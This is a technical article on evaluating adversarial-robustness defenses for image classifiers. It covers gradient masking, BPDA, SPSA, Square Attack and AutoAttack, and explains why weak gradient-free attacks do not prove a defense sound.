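BPDA's figure for PixelDefend is close to the 10% or so that SPSA reached. The two evaluations used different implementations, so the match may be partly luck, but it is reassuring that such different attacks exposed about the same weakness. BPDA needs far less computation than SPSA.

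If a replacement derivative for one component closes the gap, that component was probably causing the masking. The repaired attack also gives the defender a better attack to train against. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone, and Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training. When no good replacement derivative is available, slopes estimated over a wider region may be the best repair.

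### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) gave early advice and now carries a notice directing readers to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. The guidelines recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack. They suggest ZOO, SPSA and NES, which normally use scores, and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label and searches along the border between two classes. They include a hard-label attack because a defense can spoil the scores, for example by thresholding them, but has fewer ways to interfere by accident with an attack that uses only labels. Hard-label attacks need many more queries.

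Evaluators should then check that the gradient-free attacks succeed less often than the gradient-based ones. If they succeed more often, the guidelines call this "strong evidence for gradient masking" and advise examining the inputs involved to see whether they have something in common and why the gradient-based attack missed them. "Strong evidence" seems a little too strong until someone has ruled out faults in the attack, which are common.

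The guidelines also recommend checking that an attack has converged, meaning that doubling the number of iterations does not increase its success rate. Gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

Adaptive attacks matter most. The checklist puts them among the items that could completely invalidate an evaluation if neglected, while the request for a gradient-free and a hard-label attack is in a second group, which covers common pitfalls. Later experience suggests that even this emphasis was not enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation by 2020, up from a third in 2018, but they still broke all thirteen defenses they studied, using only known techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that had worked against an earlier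 defense without adapting it to their own.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defenses would pass every check, and they note that some of the strongest defenses don't satisfy every item. They call the checklist a "living document", and it has changed since the version of 18 February 2019. The text in their public repository now includes advice on repeating attacks from several random starting points and on plotting the loss as well as the success rate. The changelog doesn't list these additions or their dates. The advice on gradient-free attacks has not changed.

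### Comparing attacks input by input

The guidelines recommend comparing the attacks on each input separately, since averages can hide a win for the gradient-free attack. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. PGD breaks 400 of them, leaving 60% robust accuracy, and SPSA breaks 350, leaving 65%. PGD does better on average, as it should, so these figures show no sign of a problem even if SPSA broke some images that PGD did not.

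If SPSA's 350 images are all among PGD's 400, there is indeed nothing to explain. But suppose that 80 of them are new. Then the two attacks together break 480 images, and robust accuracy is 52%, not 60%. In symbols, let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator should report

mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

which is 52% here. Taking the average for each attack first and then choosing the lowest gives 60%.

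The 80 images are also worth investigating, because PGD failed on each of them even though an adversarial example existed. They make up 13% of the 600 images that seemed safe.

Some of the 80 images may have broken only because they were attacked a second time, since running PGD again from another random start would also break some new images. An evaluator should therefore run PGD from several starts before drawing a conclusion, and the guidelines suggest at least ten. If the extra starts break 70 of the 80 images, the original PGD run did not search enough. If they break only five, and PGD has converged and the code returns the best point, masking is the more likely explanation and the next step is to repair the gradient.

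## What does not follow when a gradient-free attack fails

Gradient-free attacks usually do worse than PGD, and evaluators often conclude from this that the model's gradients are sound. That conclusion assumes that the gradient-free attack would have beaten PGD if the model had been masking its gradients. A 2020 comparison of dozens of models can be used to test this assumption. Its gradient-free attack was Square Attack, which works quite differently from SPSA.

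### Square Attack

SPSA estimates a gradient and follows it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, in *Square Attack*, use random search instead, which never estimates a gradient. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack has four steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply that change throughout the square.
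3. Measure the margin. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than any so far, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

Each new square takes one query. Over a run of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves eight times. If the first squares cover 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, they are 7 pixels wide, and the last ones are single pixels.

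Square Attack only tries changes of +ε and −ε because successful perturbations under the ℓ∞ norm usually have those values almost everywhere. Its squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters each respond to a small square patch, so the attack may be weaker against other kinds of model. Unlike SPSA, it has no probe distance to set. Each new square changes a pixel by 2ε or leaves it alone, and 2ε is large enough to cross the narrow steps that make SPSA fail when δ is too small.

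A jagged loss surface can hinder random search, although Andriushchenko and colleagues say that gradient masking does not affect their attack because it uses no local gradient information. Their proof of convergence assumes a smooth loss, a slightly different way of sampling changes to the input, and no limit on the perturbation. Even then, it guarantees only that the search gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be an adversarial example.

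### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks. They called the set AutoAttack and fixed all its settings, so that evaluators would not have to tune anything:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and then continues from the best point found so far.
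- APGD on a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the border into another class, again for nine classes.
- One run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

Each run of a gradient-based attack has 100 iterations. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

The new loss fixes the problem of sharpened scores, where large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Its basic form divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the top three logits are 5.0, 3.2 and 1.0, the result is 1.8/4.0, or 0.45, and it stays the same when every logit is multiplied by 100.

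Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

### How often Square Attack gives a warning

Croce and Hein list the result of each attack separately. For six models, the table shows what an evaluator would have seen by running only APGD on cross-entropy and using Square Attack to check for masking. It also gives the accuracy under all four attacks for comparison. Most of the models are named after their designers. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

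| Model | Dataset | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Madry and colleagues | MNIST | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Kim and Wang | CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 64.2% | 29.4% |

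In the first three rows, Square Attack did much better than APGD, which correctly indicated gradient masking. The cause is clearest for Atzmon and colleagues' network, where almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Just dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and APGD with the new loss reduced accuracy to 41.2%. The Pang network shows that a gradient-free attack can outperform APGD and still greatly overestimate accuracy, since Square Attack measured 35.8% where the true figure was zero.

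The last two rows are misleading negatives. Square Attack did worse than APGD, as expected on a model with useful gradients, yet APGD had overestimated robust accuracy by 22 and 30 points. A better gradient-based attack, APGD with the new loss, exposed the error by cutting accuracy to 35.9% on Kim and Wang's network and 33.6% on Wang and Zhang's.

A negative result makes a large overestimate of robustness less likely but falls well short of ruling it out. The full results allow a rough estimate of the effect from 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested under the ℓ∞ norm. For nine of them, APGD on cross-entropy gave an accuracy more than ten points above that of the four attacks together. Square Attack beat APGD on seven of those nine and on none of the other 19. For a network picked at random from the 28, the chance of a large overestimate is therefore 32%, but it falls to two in 21, or about 10%, if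 Square Attack does not beat APGD. The sample is small, and the number of missed cases could be higher because the four attacks together can also miss adversarial examples.

Square Attack missed the two cases because it normally finds fewer adversarial examples than APGD. On 17 of the 19 networks without a large overestimate, it left accuracy between four and nine points higher than APGD did. It left accuracy about five points higher on the Kim and Wang network and the Wang and Zhang network, so their averages looked like those of a sound model. Comparing the attacks image by image might have revealed the problem if Square Attack had broken many images that APGD missed, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

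On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack beat APGD on all nine networks, including some that really are robust. One of these has a formally proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. APGD measured 95.3% and the four attacks together measured 93.96%, so APGD's estimate was at most two points too high. Small wins for Square Attack, like this one and the one on Madry and colleagues' network, are no reason to call a defense broken.

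### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defense is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its largest outputs, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs it keeps, which makes the loss jump. Between jumps the loss stays roughly constant, so the gradient at any point describes the loss only in a small region around that point.

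The designers tested the defense with transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disagree with the designers that these are the strongest kind of black-box attack. They find that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack usually can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. The designers claimed 13.1% for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training, both at a budget of 8/255.

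Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step, with a standard deviation as large as the perturbation budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second. Adversarial training alone gives far better results, so adding the defense made the network less robust.

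This attack may not have been gradient-free. The text describes estimating gradients from finite differences, as SPSA does, but the printed formula averages the model's true gradients at shifted points, which requires backpropagation. The formula is probably a mistake, because it divides by the size of the perturbations, which makes sense for finite differences but not for an average of gradients. Averaged gradients would also still leave out the jumps between plateaus that made PGD fail.

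This attack used about two million evaluations per image, 400 times as many as Square Attack uses in AutoAttack. Square Attack had left an adversarially trained network with the same defense at 20.4% accuracy. The networks may differ in detail, but most of that 20.4% was probably due to the limits of Square Attack's search.

### Why gradient-free attacks fail on weak models

In Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack failed most severely on a CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues, leaving 71.4% accuracy where APGD on cross-entropy left 2.1%. High accuracy under Square Attack can therefore be very weak evidence of robustness when nothing else is known about the model.

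A gradient-free attack can miss many adversarial examples if it makes too few queries, as SPSA did on ImageNet with small batches. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, accuracy was 46.8% under Square Attack with 5,000 queries and 31.0% under the gradient-based APGD.

**Randomized outputs.** Random noise in the scores can hide the effect of a small change. Suppose each measurement of the margin has a random error of 0.5, and a small square lowers the margin by 0.01. Averaging 20 measurements reduces the error to 0.11, which is still too large to reveal the change. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 2,500 measurements for every square. Square Attack also compares each measurement with the lowest so far, so one measurement that is too low by chance can make it reject real improvements later. SPSA also amplifies the noise because it divides the difference between two noisy measurements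 by 2δ. With δ = 0.01, an error of 0.5 in each measurement becomes an error of about 35 in the slope.

Croce and Hein ran a modified Square Attack on a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues. The attack averaged 20 measurements per square and, to save time, tried only 1,000 squares. It reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 82.4% on clean images to 78.6%, while APGD, averaging 20 gradients per step, reduced it to 48.8%. Noise does not always explain such a gap, because on another randomized model, where the randomness had little influence, accuracy was 73.1% under Square Attack and 7.2% under APGD.

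If a defense replaces the softmax with a hard maximum, the margin is 1 for every correctly classified image. SPSA then measures a slope of zero unless one of its probes changes the label. Square Attack keeps a square only if it lowers the margin, and no square does so until the label changes, so every query tests the initial stripes plus a single square. A hard-label attack avoids this problem.

### Passing the five signs of masking

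Athalye and colleagues offered their five signs of masking only as warnings, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and gives a counterexample.

The counterexample from Popovic and colleagues is parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked both kinds with ten-step PGD from five random starts, then repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise.

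At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise had 50.9% robust accuracy. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%, but averaging the gradients brought it down to 44.5%, about six points below the network without noise. The other four ways of adding noise also ended up below that network, as did all five at a budget of 2/255. A transformer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed the same pattern, although the differences were smaller.

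Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that the signs were absent and did not repeat those tests on their own networks, so the counterexample is slightly less direct. It still makes sense that the signs would miss this kind of masking, because one of them is a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, and noise weakens both. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not cover every case.

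### Recent uses of the test

Recent evaluations still treat a gradient-free attack's weak performance as evidence against masking. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, studied models that classify an image by its similarity to the training images. They found these models more robust than ordinary neural networks, and in some cases more robust than adversarially trained ones. They checked for masking by running SPSA, and concluded that there was none wherever SPSA did worse than PGD.

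Their SPSA averaged only 16 random vectors per gradient estimate, or 32 for models trained with logistic loss. Because the images have 784 pixels, the calculated cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.14 with 16 vectors and 0.20 with 32. They also capped the probe distance at 0.001, a tenth of what Uesato and colleagues used, so the probes could cross only very narrow steps in the loss. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, one kernel machine kept 69.2% accuracy under SPSA and 11.4% under PGD at a budget of 40/255. SPSA was so much weaker than PGD here that it could have remained weaker even if PGD was missing many adversarial examples. PGD's reduction of accuracy to 0.9% at 55/255 is better evidence that this model's gradients are useful.

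The evidence is weaker for another of the study's models, a Laplacian kernel machine trained with logistic loss on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. At a perturbation size of 55/255, it kept 26.0% accuracy under PGD and 30.4% under SPSA. PGD's exact gradients should have given it a bigger advantage over SPSA's rough estimates, so this result needs a stronger test. The study used cross-entropy loss for all of these attacks, including APGD, the only part of AutoAttack it ran. Running Square Attack and AutoAttack's other losses would have been an obvious next step.

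Yadav and colleagues did find masking in one family of models, which approximate a Laplacian kernel with randomly chosen features. SPSA reduced the accuracy of these models well below the white-box figure. The researchers attribute this to how the features are drawn, which produces some extremely high frequencies. Such features oscillate rapidly as the image changes, so the gradient at a single point can be misleading. SPSA probably smooths out some of the oscillation because it evaluates the model at separated points. This result makes the study's negative results somewhat more credible, because it shows that the same kind of SPSA test could detect severe masking in a related model, and that even a weak attack can give a convincing positive result.

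Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, use a stricter rule in their audit of a small simulated quantum model that detects false data in a power grid. They require that the loss SPSA reaches on an example not exceed the loss PGD reaches. This rule can show that SPSA found a better direction even if neither attack changed the label. However, they check only one example per trained model. All 50 checks passed, although ten reused earlier evaluations. If SPSA could beat PGD on one input in ten, ten independent checks would still all pass 35% of the time.

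Friedewald and colleagues' SPSA may also have been unable to use the whole budget. It starts from zero and takes ten steps, with an update magnitude of 0.02t^(−0.602) at step t. If each value moves by this amount, the steps add up to about 0.089, well short of the largest budget of 0.15. PGD's ten steps add up to 2.5 times the budget. Masking seems unlikely in this model, since the attacks cut its accuracy to 6.5%. Friedewald and colleagues also say that passing their checks is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

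Software defaults can cause the same problem. The SPSA code in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, defaults to 128 random vectors and a single iteration. The attack starts from the unaltered image and uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam's first step moves each pixel by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the default attack changes no pixel by more than about 0.01. That is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, and a thirtieth of the code's own default budget of 0.3 (the accompanying description gives 8/255). An evaluator who keeps the default number of iterations is therefore testing a much smaller perturbation than the one reported. Reaching the edge of the CIFAR-10 budget takes at least four iterations, and a serious search takes many more.
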